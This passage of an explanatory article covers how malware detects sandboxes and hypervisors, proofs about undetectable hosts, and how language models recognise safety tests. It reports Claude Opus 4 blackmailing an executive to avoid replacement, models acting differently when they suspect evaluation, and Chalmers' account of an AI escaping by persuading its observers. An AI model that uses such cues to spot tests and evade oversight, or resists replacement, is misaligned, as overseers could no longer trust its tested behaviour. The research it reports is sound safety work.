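The test was easier than it sounds because 50 of the 98 sandbox records came from one search engine, whose automated systems had found the program on the web and run it. The researchers divided the records at random, so the trees had probably seen many similar sandboxes in training. The result is good evidence that the trees could recognise more sandboxes from the same operators, but weaker evidence that they could recognise sandboxes from new operators.

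Miramirkhani and colleagues repeatedly removed the most useful sign and retrained the decision trees. Accuracy stayed above 90 per cent even after they removed 20 signs, so the result didn't depend on a few that a sandbox's operator could easily fake.

The signs of wear also have to be consistent with each other and with the computer's age. Sandboxes tended to have older installation dates than users' computers, yet showed less wear. Miramirkhani and colleagues used data from real users to build a statistical model that estimates a computer's age from its wear. Its estimates were much less accurate for sandboxes, because their wear didn't match their installation dates. Adding 3,000 cookies to an otherwise empty PC may only create another inconsistency.

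### Why a real processor doesn't help

A sandbox on bare metal passes every accurate test of its processor but can still fail a test for signs of use. Kirat and colleagues had partly anticipated this problem by putting saved passwords, a browsing history and documents on BareCloud's machines, although they did so mainly to see what malware would do with them. Conversely, a virtual machine that someone uses every day for work could easily pass the test for signs of use. That test checks the program's surroundings for evidence that somebody uses the computer, which has little to do with its hardware.

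Imitating a well-used PC is harder than imitating a processor in one way, because there is no manual to follow. It is easier in another, because a browsing history is only data, and a host can provide it without slowing the guest down, so there is no delay to hide. An operator could even copy the disk of a real, well-used PC, if its owner agreed to expose their private files to malware. But if the sandbox kept returning to that snapshot, the most recent activity would look older every day.

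Malware can also recognize a sandbox by simpler signs, such as unusually little memory, which lets the operator run many sandboxes on one server. *SandPrint* sent 20 analysis services a program that recorded such details, and received data from 76 sandboxes. The paper suspects that many of these had obtained the program through automatic exchanges between services. A malware author may therefore be able to study a private sandbox by submitting a harmless-looking file to a public one.

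Malware writers developed checks for a human user alongside these methods. The 2018 survey *Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques* found that evasive malware mainly looked for the characteristics of known sandboxes, but that newer malware used "reverse Turing tests" to detect human interaction. In 2023, researchers described a version of the password-stealing program LummaC2 that analysed the path of the mouse cursor and did nothing until the movement looked human.

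### Real computers disguised as sandboxes

The owner of a real PC can protect it from malware that stays inactive in virtual machines by making the PC look like one. Chen, Andersen and colleagues proposed this defence in *Towards an Understanding of Anti-virtualization and Anti-debugging Behavior in Modern Malware* (2008). The PC shows some of the signs that such malware checks for, such as traces of virtual-machine software. Malware that relies on those signs misidentifies the PC as a virtual machine and stays inactive.

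Disguising a real PC as an analyst's virtual machine works best against malware that checks names, files and settings, which are easy to fake. It works less well against malware that tests the processor's timing, because the PC would have to slow down particular instructions to look like a virtual machine. The disguise can also block legitimate software that refuses to run in a virtual machine, and it doesn't stop malware that never checks.

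Even a genuine sign of virtualization doesn't prove that an analyst is running the program. Like Garfinkel and colleagues, Raffetseder and colleagues pointed out in 2007 that a virtual machine might be a company's working server. Ten years later, Miramirkhani and colleagues reported that the number of malware samples relying on checks for virtual machines had begun to fall, because a virtual machine could be as valuable to attack as a physical one.

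Disguised PCs push malware authors in the same direction. Suppose malware reaches 1,000 computers that look like virtual machines. If all are sandboxes, its author gains by having it stay quiet. If 900 are disguised PCs, staying quiet avoids 100 sandboxes but gives up 900 victims, so the author may remove the check. The disguise then no longer protects those 900 PCs, but analysts can see what the malware does in the 100 sandboxes.

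## What has been proved about detecting a hypervisor, 2009–2025

A mathematical proof can cover tests and hosts that nobody has written yet, whereas malware authors can test only for faults they have thought of, and analysts can fix only the faults they know about. Three theorems published since 2009 make different assumptions about the host's memory and about time, so all three can be true even though they seem to conflict. The first is that no guest can detect a perfect hypervisor, the second is that a perfect hypervisor can't exist, and the third is that a computer can simulate a whole world that includes the computer itself.

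### Why both runs end in the same verdict

The basic proof compares two runs of the same guest, one on bare metal and one under a host in a closed setting. Let *s*(*t*) be the guest's state after *t* steps on bare metal, including its program and everything it has stored. Let *x*(*t*) be whatever arrives from outside at that step, such as a key press, a packet or a clock reading. The machine's rule *F* gives the next state:

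*s*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*s*(*t*), *x*(*t*)).

Let *v*(*t*) be the state that the guest appears to have after *t* steps under the host. Suppose that both runs start in the same state, that the host applies *F* correctly, and that the guest receives the same input at the same step in both. If *v*(*t*) equals *s*(*t*), then *v*(*t* + 1) equals *s*(*t* + 1), because both result from applying *F* to the same state and input. Since the two runs start out equal, they never differ. If the guest prints a verdict at any step, it prints the same verdict on both machines, so the verdict is wrong on one of them.

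A guest can also send messages and wait for replies, so its inputs may depend on what it does. The proof still holds, because if the two runs have been identical so far, the guest has sent the same messages in both, and surroundings that respond by the same rule will send the same replies.

Clock readings are inputs, so a timing test depends on the time the guest sees. Suppose a guest reads the clock, executes CPUID a million times, reads the clock again, and prints "virtual" if more than a second has passed. On bare metal this takes 0.1 seconds. A simulator that is 25,000 times slower needs about 42 minutes, but its virtual clock advances by 0.1 seconds, so the guest prints "real". Lowering the limit to 0.05 seconds would make the guest print "virtual" in the simulator, but also on bare metal.

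The proof covers every program, including one that contains the host's complete source code. Such a program could compute exactly how the host would treat it and still be unable to determine whether the host was there.

A chip with a secret signing key is an exception, because the host's author doesn't know all of *F*. The two runs then differ, but the host can still force the same verdict by tampering with the guest's signature check.

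### Guests that use random numbers

The proof so far assumes that the guest is deterministic. To include chance, Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, gives the machine an extra input tape already filled with random bits, a standard technique in computer science. For any particular tape, the guest is deterministic, so it gives the same verdict on both machines. If every tape is as likely on one machine as on the other, the guest prints "virtual" with the same probability *p* on both.

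Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide which machine the guest runs on. The guest is right with probability *p* if it is on the host and 1 − *p* if it is on bare metal. Its overall chance of being right is

½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½.

No use of random numbers can make the guest's verdict better than a guess.

The same reasoning applies to timing. A real disk takes slightly different times to answer identical requests, so the host only needs to produce each sequence of clock readings with the same probability as the real machine would.

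A host may get those probabilities slightly wrong. Let ε be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two machines give to any event the guest could observe. The best possible test is then right with probability ½ + ε/2, which is 50.05 per cent if ε is 0.001. Enough independent repetitions would make the guest almost certain which machine it is on. But *n* repetitions can't raise its chance of being right above ½ + *n*ε/2, so with the same ε it would need at least 900 to be right 95 per cent of the time. A malware sandbox that restores a snapshot after each run erases the results the guest has recorded.

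### Undecidable or indistinguishable?

After the dispute over Blue Pill, some people suggested that software could protect a PC from such rootkits by checking whether it was running on a virtual machine. Gueron and Seifert responded in 2009 by proving that, "under a classical VM model", telling a virtual environment from a native one is undecidable. They added that the result has practical implications for related problems in virtualization.

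A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. This doesn't mean, as people often assume, that nobody can tell two things apart. The halting problem is undecidable, yet a program's text and input determine whether it halts, and for many individual programs the answer is easy to find.

In the two runs above, the guest has the same information on both machines. Even an oracle that correctly decides whether any given program halts would not help it tell the machines apart, because the guest would send the oracle the same queries in both runs and get the same answers.

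An undecidable problem must have infinitely many cases, because an algorithm can solve any finite set of cases by looking up the answers in a table. Undecidability therefore doesn't show that any particular hypervisor is hard to detect. Red Pill detected VMware on a single-processor PC with one instruction, and no theorem about hypervisors in general contradicts that.

Wilson, Dickey and colleagues (2022), in *A Relative Church-Turing-Deutsch Thesis from Special Relativity and Undecidability*, consider a "global" Turing machine that simulates a "local" one. They prove that the local machine can't compute how many global steps pass between two of its own unless the global machine supplies that number. They call this problem undecidable in the same sense as the halting problem, although it is really a case of indistinguishability.

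The proof relies on the local machine being unable to read any of the states that the global machine goes through between local steps, which is a much simpler fact than the halting problem. Suppose that one host needs 10 steps for each guest step and another needs 1,000. The guest goes through the same states on both, so anything it calculates from them will be the same on both. Anyone who can watch the host only has to count its steps. The result is correct, but it shows that the guest lacks information that a more powerful guest would lack too.

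The paper also shows that a host can make its guest seem faster than the host is. When the guest asks for a difficult calculation, the host stops the guest's clock, does the calculation, and supplies the answer by the guest's next tick. Wilson and colleagues use this to argue that an ordinary computer could simulate a quantum one without any slowdown the guest could measure. A guest in a closed setting therefore can't rely on a timed test of quantum hardware, because the test's deadline would be on the virtual clock, which the host can stop.

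Their last theorem on detection concerns hosts that save work by approximating. Suppose a guest can only measure a quantity as lying between 2.9 and 3.1, and then requests its square. Any answer from 8.41 to 9.61 is consistent with the measurement. If the true value is 3.02, its square is 9.1204, but the guest can't prove that a reply of 9.1 is an approximation.

That holds for a single reply. If the guest sends a thousand such queries and every answer has exactly one decimal place, that is good evidence that something is rounding. To stay hidden over many queries, the host must give answers that are about as likely as the real ones, not just possible.

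### Can there be a perfect hypervisor?

Guri (2025), in *On the Impossibility of a Perfect Hypervisor*, defines a perfect hypervisor by two conditions:

1. Every program's observable behaviour is exactly what it would be on bare metal.
2. The hypervisor adds no delay and uses none of the machine's resources.

The second condition rules out the differences in timing and resources that Popek and Goldberg had allowed.

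Guri's first theorem is that a guest can't detect a perfect hypervisor with any program, measurement or timing test. The proof is the same as above, that identical runs give identical verdicts. The theorem adds little to the definition, which already requires everything observable to be the same. Unlike the basic proof, though, it doesn't need a closed setting, because a perfect hypervisor causes no delay that an outside clock could reveal.

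The second theorem is that no machine with finite resources can have a perfect hypervisor. Guri argues that because bare metal can run the hypervisor, a perfect hypervisor must be able to run a copy of itself in exactly the same way. That copy must be able to run another, and so on. The machine is finite, so at some depth the next copy won't start. Guri treats this failure as something that wouldn't happen on bare metal, and concludes that the hypervisor isn't perfect.

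But nesting fails at some depth on real hardware too. A machine with 256 kilobytes of memory has room for twelve copies of a 20-kilobyte hypervisor, and the thirteenth fails. A program already running under one copy can start only eleven more, because the first occupies 20 kilobytes. Nesting eventually fails in both cases, so a program can't detect the hypervisor just by waiting for a failure. It would have to count the copies, and it could discover the same shortage by filling the memory with data and reading it back.

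Guri's conclusion is still right, and a counting argument proves it without nesting. A hypervisor needs some storage to hold its own instructions. If it takes even one bit, the remaining bits have only half as many states as the whole machine, so at least two of the states that a guest could reach on bare metal must be represented the same way under the hypervisor. A program whose next step depends on which of the two it is in will then go wrong in at least one of them. Compressing the guest's data doesn't help, because there are still too few patterns to represent every state.

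This argument depends on the host and the imitated machine being the same size. A computer with 16 gigabytes of memory can imitate one with 8 and keep the emulator and its records in the other 8. That emulator is far from perfect compared with the host hardware, since it uses half of the memory and may run thousands of times slower. But the guest can compare its machine only with how an 8-gigabyte computer should behave. In a closed setting with a virtual clock, a correct emulator behaves exactly that way, and Guri's second theorem doesn't apply.

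A host can therefore be undetectable without being perfect in Guri's sense, as long as the guest cannot observe the extra time or resources the imitation uses. A guest that needs a network connection or a useful speed usually can observe them, which is why Garfinkel and colleagues were pessimistic about transparency in practice.

### When a test finds nothing

For any run on bare metal, some possible host could produce the same run, so a guest that finds no sign of a host may be on bare metal or on a good enough host. It has ruled out only the hosts that its tests would have caught. In an extreme example from Epler, a check running inside an emulator reported a native machine 1,000 times in a row. A guest can detect a host by finding a fault that no real computer shares, and many hosts have such faults.

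A reader commenting on OS/2 Museum, a website about old software, says that a program is definitely in a virtual machine if the processor's hypervisor bit is set, but may or may not be in one if the bit is clear. A clear bit is easy to fake, because someone setting up a virtual machine in VMware can change the values that the processor's identification instruction returns.

Even "definitely" is slightly too strong. According to the same discussion, changing a physical computer's microcode to make it identify itself as virtual would be hard but not technically impossible.

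An anomaly reveals a host only if real hardware can't produce it. In 1994, a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium sometimes divided incorrectly. On the faulty chips, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 came out as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. A guest program that checked this result only against the manual would have wrongly reported that it was running on an emulator.

Red Pill could raise a similar false alarm on computers with several cores. C Code Run (2009), a programming site, estimated that on a four-core PC with no hypervisor, the test would report a virtual machine 75 per cent of the time. Even if the test also detected every real hypervisor, a positive result would raise the probability that one was present from 50 per cent to only 57 per cent.

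A test that finds no host can still be useful evidence. Suppose a program is equally likely to be on bare metal or under a host, and its test would detect 90 per cent of possible hosts. If the test finds nothing, the probability of a host falls from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. A second test lowers it further only if it detects hosts that the first one missed. If one host in a hundred would pass every test the program could run, no amount of testing can bring the probability below about 1 per cent.

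The guest's tests can't measure that one-in-a-hundred figure, because the hosts in question pass them. The guest has to estimate it from information about who builds such hosts and what they would gain, all of which reached it through the machine it is running on.

### A computer that simulates its own world

Guri's result might suggest that a computer could never simulate anything that includes the computer itself. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) raises a similar difficulty about universes. If the inhabitants of a simulated universe run their own simulations, the computer at the top has to supply the resources for every level below it.

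Wolpert proves that a computer can simulate the world it is part of if its memory can grow without limit and its answer can arrive after the moment it describes. He divides the world into a computer and an environment that has a finite number of possible states. A computable rule *G* gives the state of both after any length of time *T*, if the environment starts in state *w* and the computer starts with program *n*. He seeks a program that reads *w*, runs for a while, and stops with a complete description of the world at time *T*, including the computer's own state at *T*.

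To apply *G*, the program needs its own text, *n*, because that is part of how the world began. It can't simply contain a copy of itself along with other instructions, since it would then have to be longer than itself. In 1938, the logician Stephen Kleene proved a theorem that avoids this problem. It implies that a program can work out its own text without storing a full copy. The following instruction does something similar in English:

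Write this out twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this out twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Applying the instruction to the quoted words produces the whole instruction, although those words are only about half of it. Wolpert's program uses the same kind of trick to obtain *n*, then calculates *G*(*T*, *w*, *n*).

The computer always produces its answer after time *T*. If it had finished by then, its memory at time *T* would hold a description of the whole world at that moment, including the memory itself. The description would therefore have to contain itself plus a description of the environment, which no finite text can do.

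One of Wolpert's examples shows how this can work without an endless chain of simulations inside simulations. The computer records the state of its environment and then only counts until step 1,000. Afterwards, it calculates the environment's state at step 1,000 and writes this down next to a description of itself at that step, which it knows because it was only counting. If the calculation takes another 50,000 steps, the computer finishes at step 51,000 with an accurate description of the world 50,000 steps earlier. The computer in that description hasn't started simulating anything, so the description doesn't have to include another simulation. Wolpert calls this a mild form of "cheating" and also describes a version that calculates a series of past states as it runs.

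The counting argument against perfect hypervisors would apply here too if the computer had a fixed amount of memory, because it couldn't store every possible state of its own memory and of something else as well. Wolpert's theorem also assumes that the world follows computable rules and contains a universal computer. He doesn't claim that our universe meets these conditions, and he leaves open whether the impossibility of copying unknown quantum states would rule out self-simulation.

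Wolpert argues that if a world simulates itself, its inhabitants could not find out by any experiment which level they are on. This follows from the basic proof, because the inhabitants of both levels go through the same states. The simulated level runs late, but only someone outside it could measure the delay. The host could even run the simulation with fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data without decrypting it. If the simulation's owners lost the key, they would be unable to read it, but life inside would continue as before.

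Wolpert also uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can determine, from a description of a universe's rules, whether that universe can simulate itself. This problem is undecidable in the strict sense, because each description determines the answer but no general method can find it. A halting oracle could help with this problem, but it would not help a universe's inhabitants work out which level they are on.

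## Language models as emulators and as test subjects, 2010–2026

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed that people should develop advanced AI inside a simulated world and study its behavior there before deciding whether to give it access to the real one. The AI could act freely in its own world but could not act directly on ours. Chalmers called the ideal version a "leakproof singularity", the singularity being a runaway growth in machine intelligence. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's account of his 2009 talk on the idea, Chalmers thought simulated evolution was the most promising route to such an AI, and one of his rules was "no red pills".

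Chalmers doubted that anyone could keep such a world sealed and still get any use out of it. A simulation is pointless if nobody observes it, but observing it lets out information that affects the observers, who can also let the AI out. An AI that understood people well enough could persuade them to release it through its behavior, even if it never spoke to them directly. The designers would therefore also have to stop information getting in. They couldn't talk to the AI or let it read human writing, and they would have to avoid quirks in the simulated world that hinted at a designer.

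He concluded that a vastly superhuman AI would almost certainly escape if it wanted to, but that simulated worlds were a sensible precaution for earlier systems. A perfect emulator wouldn't have changed his mind, because the vulnerability is the person watching the AI.

A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of human writing to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. That writing includes descriptions of computers, sandboxes and safety tests, so a language model can imitate a computer fairly convincingly and can also recognise some imitations when it is placed inside them.

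### A Linux terminal made of text

In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jonas Degrave asked it to act as a Linux terminal and reply only with what the terminal would show. It listed directories, created a file and later displayed the file's contents. When he entered a short program to find the first ten prime numbers, it printed them correctly. The imaginary computer had no graphics processor but had an internet connection, which Degrave used to visit an imaginary version of OpenAI's website and chat with the assistant there. Willison (2022), a programmer who linked to Degrave's post, called the results "surprisingly realistic" and described the assistant's replies as hallucinated.

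The inefficient prime-number program took about 30 seconds on Degrave's laptop, but ChatGPT answered in about 10, and he joked that the virtual machine was already faster. ChatGPT was faster because it printed the likely output without running the program, and the list of the first ten primes is among the best known in mathematics.

A less familiar calculation, such as hashing a file, would show the difference between a language model and a real computer. Linux has a command that computes a file's hash and prints it as 64 letters and digits. A language model can easily print 64 characters that look like a hash to anyone reading the screen, but a real computer given the same file would almost certainly print different ones.

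An emulator has a state, and each of its steps must match a step of the machine it imitates. ChatGPT's terminal had no state apart from the text of the conversation. If the conversation grew longer than the model could read, the files mentioned at the beginning would be gone. The terminal also had no guest in the usual sense, since no program was running. If Degrave had typed Red Pill, the one-instruction test for VMware, ChatGPT would have printed a plausible result without measuring anything.

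### Language models that can run any program

A language model can be part of a universal machine if it is given external memory. A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, and *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) points out that a deterministic model with this limit is, by itself, equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. Schuurmans gave Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B an external memory and used it to run a known universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols.

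The model served as the processor, and a short Python program managed the memory. Each cycle had three steps:

1. The Python program fetched the prompt for the Turing machine's current state and inserted the symbol on the current square of the tape.
2. The model replied with a line specifying which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter.
3. The Python program found these instructions by simple pattern matching and updated the memory.

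Schuurmans kept the Python program too simple to be universal by itself. He also set the model to choose the most likely token every time, so that the same prompt would always produce the same reply. The 15 states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29 different prompts. He tested all 29, and the model answered each one correctly. These prompts cover every possible step, so any sequence of steps will also be correct, however long.

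He called the model's behaviour "brittle". Some other models failed. He couldn't get reliable results from instructions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else", so he had to reword them to leave out the "otherwise".

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, used the text itself as the tape instead of the separate memory. The model reads the first two symbols of a long string and adds one or two new ones to the end. The first symbol is then removed, and the process repeats. Logicians have known since 1963 that such systems, called Lag systems, can be universal. Schuurmans and colleagues constructed one with 2,027 rules, wrote the rules into a prompt for Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001, and checked that the model applied each rule correctly.

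Only 16 of the rules produce two symbols, but the proof depends on them. Without them, the string would stay the same length, and the system would be a linear bounded automaton, the limited machine in Pratt's objection to the proof about Wolfram's smallest Turing machine.

Schuurmans and colleagues conclude that the model is already a general-purpose computer. This is true in the sense of the theorem, but the method is too slow to be practical. On a string of 100 symbols, moving the simulated Turing machine one square to the left takes 200 calls to the model, and one square to the right takes nearly a million. An ordinary chat service also doesn't slide through a string this way, so a small outside program has to do it.

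The model's contribution is also modest. It looks up a pair of symbols in a list of rules already in its prompt. The paper proves that a table recording what follows each short sequence of symbols would be enough for universality if someone used it in the same way. The achievement is making a model trained on ordinary text follow such a table without a mistake.

Neither paper therefore shows that Degrave's terminal was an emulator. Schuurmans could check every prompt the model would receive because there were only 29, but a person at a Linux terminal can type anything, and nobody had checked ChatGPT's answers to every possible command. A model that is universal with the right prompt can still be wrong about what a particular program will print.

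### Right reply, wrong state

Imitation and emulation differ most clearly in the hidden state. Suppose an agent, a model that acts by using software tools, buys shares through a simulated investment system. The simulation may reply "Purchase completed", exactly as the real system would, but the real system would also reduce the cash balance, increase the holding and add a line to the transaction log.

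Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, tested the two parts separately. They took 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments and ran the real code to obtain the correct results. Each model then received the full state before the call and the code of the tool, and had to predict both the reply and every change to the state. When the correct number of changes was zero, all seven models predicted the state correctly in at least 99 per cent of cases. These are the results of four of them on the 300 calls that did change something:

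| Model | Reply exactly right | New state exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 81.7% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.7% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72.7% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.7% | 10.0% |

When a call should have made three or more changes and these four models got the state wrong, the reply was still perfect in 50 to 64 per cent of cases. When a call should have made five or more changes, many models predicted none.

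The test is harsh in that some of the changes include values that exist only when the code runs (such as the time on the computer's clock), which a model cannot predict by reading the code. The main results also come from models answering without extended reasoning. But neither limitation explains why the models so often left out changes that the code they were given specified.

*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with extended reasoning on harder tasks. Like a model playing a terminal, they received only the history of earlier actions and replies, not the current state. The 1,632 tasks came from programming, business software, games, mathematics and dialogue. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, with 49.57 per cent correct, followed by Grok 4.6 with 28.13 per cent. There were 631 tasks that no model solved.

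The 20 models averaged 43.49 per cent when the action changed nothing, and 5.10 per cent when it changed objects that it didn't name. In 952 of the tasks, the action had such indirect effects and the answer also depended on something more than 40 turns back. GPT-6 Astra got 33.5 per cent of these right, while the median for the other 19 models was 2.2 per cent.

Most tasks with indirect effects also have very long histories, so the results don't show which of the two makes them hard. The averages also somewhat understate the models' ability, because four Claude models refused 3,696 requests, mostly under safeguards against cyberattacks, and every refusal counted as a failure. The study comes from Patronus AI, which makes one of the models tested, but that model came 19th. GPT-6 Astra's lead suggests models could improve a great deal at keeping track of a hidden state.

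Even a much better model would have trouble with long runs, and an ordinary emulator carries out thousands of instructions before a game's title screen appears. A simulator that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, has about a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake and about a 0.004 per cent chance of completing 1,000.

### Simulated tools in safety tests

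A simulator can make mistakes and still be useful for some purposes. In 2023, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues released ToolEmu, an early system for testing the safety of AI agents by simulating their tools in text. Testing whether an agent would mishandle a bank account or delete the wrong files normally requires building a safe copy of the bank or the computer. In ToolEmu, when the agent called a tool, GPT-4 wrote what the tool might return, based on a description of the tool and the earlier calls. Another prompt had GPT-4 invent circumstances in which a careless agent would be likely to do harm. A language model then read the transcript and judged whether the agent had done anything dangerous.

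*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the safest agent tested with ToolEmu failed in 23.9 per cent of cases. Human reviewers judged that 68.8 per cent of the failures ToolEmu identified could happen with real tools. If 68.8 per cent of the safest agent's failures were genuine, its rate of genuine failures would be about 16 per cent, plus any that ToolEmu missed.

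That is good enough for finding possible dangers, since a person can check each reported failure, but it is much less useful for showing that an agent is safe. The 68.8 per cent figure covers only the failures ToolEmu found, and a simulated tool might never present the situation in which the agent would fail.

Li and colleagues surveyed 40 tests of agent safety and found that the more realistic ones tended to report more unsafe behaviour. Realism may not be the cause, because the tests also differed in their tasks and in what counted as unsafe. When Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four of the tests, the safety rankings hardly agreed, scoring 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

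Researchers have since used simulated tools to train agents as well as to test them. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) describes a simulator that takes a set of rules, an example conversation and the history so far, and writes the next reply from a tool or a human user without running any real tool. Agents trained on its output scored higher than GPT-4 on average across the paper's benchmarks, so agents can evidently learn useful skills from an inexact simulator.

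*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) uses a free model with only 8 billion parameters to simulate the whole environment, including the tasks, users and tools. Another language model graded 100 of the resulting runs on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the simulated users 4.64, the tools 3.77 and the overall fidelity 3.88. The paper argues that a simulator used for training doesn't need to be perfect.

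The grades are weak evidence of fidelity, because a language model grading a transcript mostly judges whether the replies look right. EnvSimBench shows how often a reply can be right while the state behind it is wrong. Saban and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning rewards whatever works, so an agent trained in a simulator may learn to exploit such errors instead of learning how the real system behaves.

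The agent could also detect the simulation from these errors. Liu and colleagues write that when the reply is right and the state is wrong, the agent sees no sign of a problem. This is true of the first reply, but an agent that buys shares, reads "Purchase completed" and then asks for its balance may get the old balance. A delay or bug in a real system could produce the same result, so one inconsistency proves little, though a long series of them would be much better evidence.

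### What a model can observe

A language model running as a guest receives far less information about its processor than Red Pill or the TLB test did. Schuurmans and colleagues treat a deterministic model as a function that takes a string of tokens and returns the next one. The model has no instruction for reading a clock, a register or a cache. The next token is the same whether the host takes a millisecond or a week to produce it. An emulated chip that does the same arithmetic as a real one also produces the same tokens, so the model has no difference to detect.

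However, different real chips don't always do the same arithmetic. They store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can matter. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 comes to 1.00 if the chip adds from left to right, because it rounds away each 0.004. It comes to 1.01 if the chip adds the two small numbers first. A language model does billions of such sums for every token, and when two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

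Cheng Zhang and colleagues used these differences in 2024 to work out what hardware a model was running on. Their method was meant for customers who pay for a model on one type of chip and suspect that the provider is using a cheaper one. It identified the chip with 83.9 to 100 per cent accuracy when it had access to the model's internals, and was up to three times as accurate as guessing when it had only the outputs.

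This helps an outsider, who can compare the answers with those from a known chip, which the model usually can't do. Someone could in principle find a prompt so finely balanced that the model answers "yes" on one chip and "no" on another. In Lettieri's sense, a program observes whatever its behaviour depends on, so that model would be observing its hardware. But an emulator that copied the chip's rounding would get the same answer as the chip, so the answer would help distinguish kinds of arithmetic, but not real hardware from emulated hardware.

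An AI agent usually involves two computers. The model runs on specialised processors in a data centre. The commands it writes run on a second machine, often a virtual one, and the results come back to the model as text. An agent can run a detector on the second machine and find a hypervisor. This reveals nothing about the processors that run the model and, as with malware that finds a hypervisor, very little about whether anyone is testing the agent.

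In 2010, Chalmers suggested running an AI's mind separately from the physics of its simulated world, because this would take less computing power. An AI that examined its simulated body would then find no brain, and might reasonably conclude, as Descartes did, that mind and matter are separate substances. An agent that searches its virtual machine for its own model would likewise find nothing, because the model normally runs outside it.

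The model's only evidence about its situation is therefore the content around it, such as file names, dates, the wording of a request or the behaviour of a supposed colleague. Malware that counts cookies to detect a sandbox relies on similar evidence.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's judgment, right or wrong, that it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each prompt or transcript was to come from a test.

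They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a small group of people scored 0.92. Both models and people recognised tests more easily when the transcript showed an agent using tools than when it showed an ordinary chat. The models were also much better than chance at identifying what a test was for.

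The question indicated to the models that they might be looking at a test. The scores therefore show that the models could tell whether something was a test when asked, but not how often they would consider the possibility during a task. Some of the tests were also well-known public benchmarks, so a model that had seen their questions in training could recognise them without detecting anything artificial about them.

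A model that scores well in such a study may still be unreliable at spotting tests in practice. If tests are as rare as malicious hypervisors, most flags will be false here too. If one conversation in 1,000 is a test, and a model flags 80 per cent of tests and 20 per cent of real conversations, fewer than one in 200 of the flagged conversations will be tests. Needham and colleagues' measure doesn't capture this, because it doesn't depend on how common tests are.

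### Suspicions that models write down

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can count how often it mentions a test. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, and OpenAI did this in a study published in September 2025, which put models in situations where they might secretly break a rule or withhold information. In one experimental training run, the share of the model's reasoning that showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent.

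Anthropic published a similar figure that month for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In test situations invented by another AI model, Sonnet 4.5 remarked in about 13 per cent of the transcripts that it might be in a test.

These figures may exaggerate the problem, because a model could write "this may be a test" and then do what it would have done anyway. A rise from 2 to 20.6 per cent might mean only that the model had begun to write down more of its guesses. The figures could also be too low, because a model could respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

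There is evidence that awareness of being tested affects the behaviour of at least some models. In June 2025, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in an invented company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and asked it to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs where it concluded that it was being tested.

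The comparison has a weakness because Anthropic didn't control whether the model concluded that a situation was real. Whatever led to that conclusion might also have made blackmail more likely. Apollo and OpenAI did alter models' awareness of being evaluated, and found that the models took fewer covert actions when they were aware than when they weren't.

Anthropic looked for awareness that the model didn't express, which a count of written remarks would miss. The researchers identified patterns of activity inside Sonnet 4.5 that accompanied fake or suspicious situations, then suppressed those patterns and repeated the tests. The model behaved worse in some cases. This supports the second interpretation, but not conclusively, because suppressing a pattern may also disturb other things.

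In 2025, Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem altered test awareness inside several openly available reasoning models and measured, among other things, how readily the models complied with harmful requests. The size and direction of the effect varied between models, so testers can't correct their results by assuming that a model always behaves better when it suspects it is being tested.

By February 2026 the problem had begun to limit what testers were willing to conclude. Apollo examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model very often mentioned that it was being tested. According to Anthropic's report on the model, Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without a lot of further work.

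### Making tests more realistic

One remedy is to remove the signs that reveal a test, but the first difficulty is deciding what realism means. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of artificial environments for agents, distinguishes correctness from fidelity. A correct environment works as its designers specified, while a faithful one works much like the real system. For example, a simulated bank with three customers, all named Test User, could be correct without being faithful.

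The survey also describes a "Web Turing Score", for which a language model judge tries to tell real environments from synthetic ones. The measure is convenient, but a good score is falsely reassuring if the model under test notices things that the judge misses.

Test harnesses often add their own clues that an agent is being tested. Reviewers of GlobeBench's tasks gave nearly all of them high marks for accuracy but disagreed more about whether they looked real. In most of the lower ratings, reviewers mentioned special tools or error messages that the benchmark had added. An agent could detect these too, just as malware can detect the software that an analyst has installed to watch it.

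Anthropic tried to filter out such clues in Petri, its open-source program for having one model test another. A version released in January 2026 checks whether the testing model's next message would look realistic and, if not, has it write another. The check reduced how often Claude models showed awareness of the test, but they still sometimes did.

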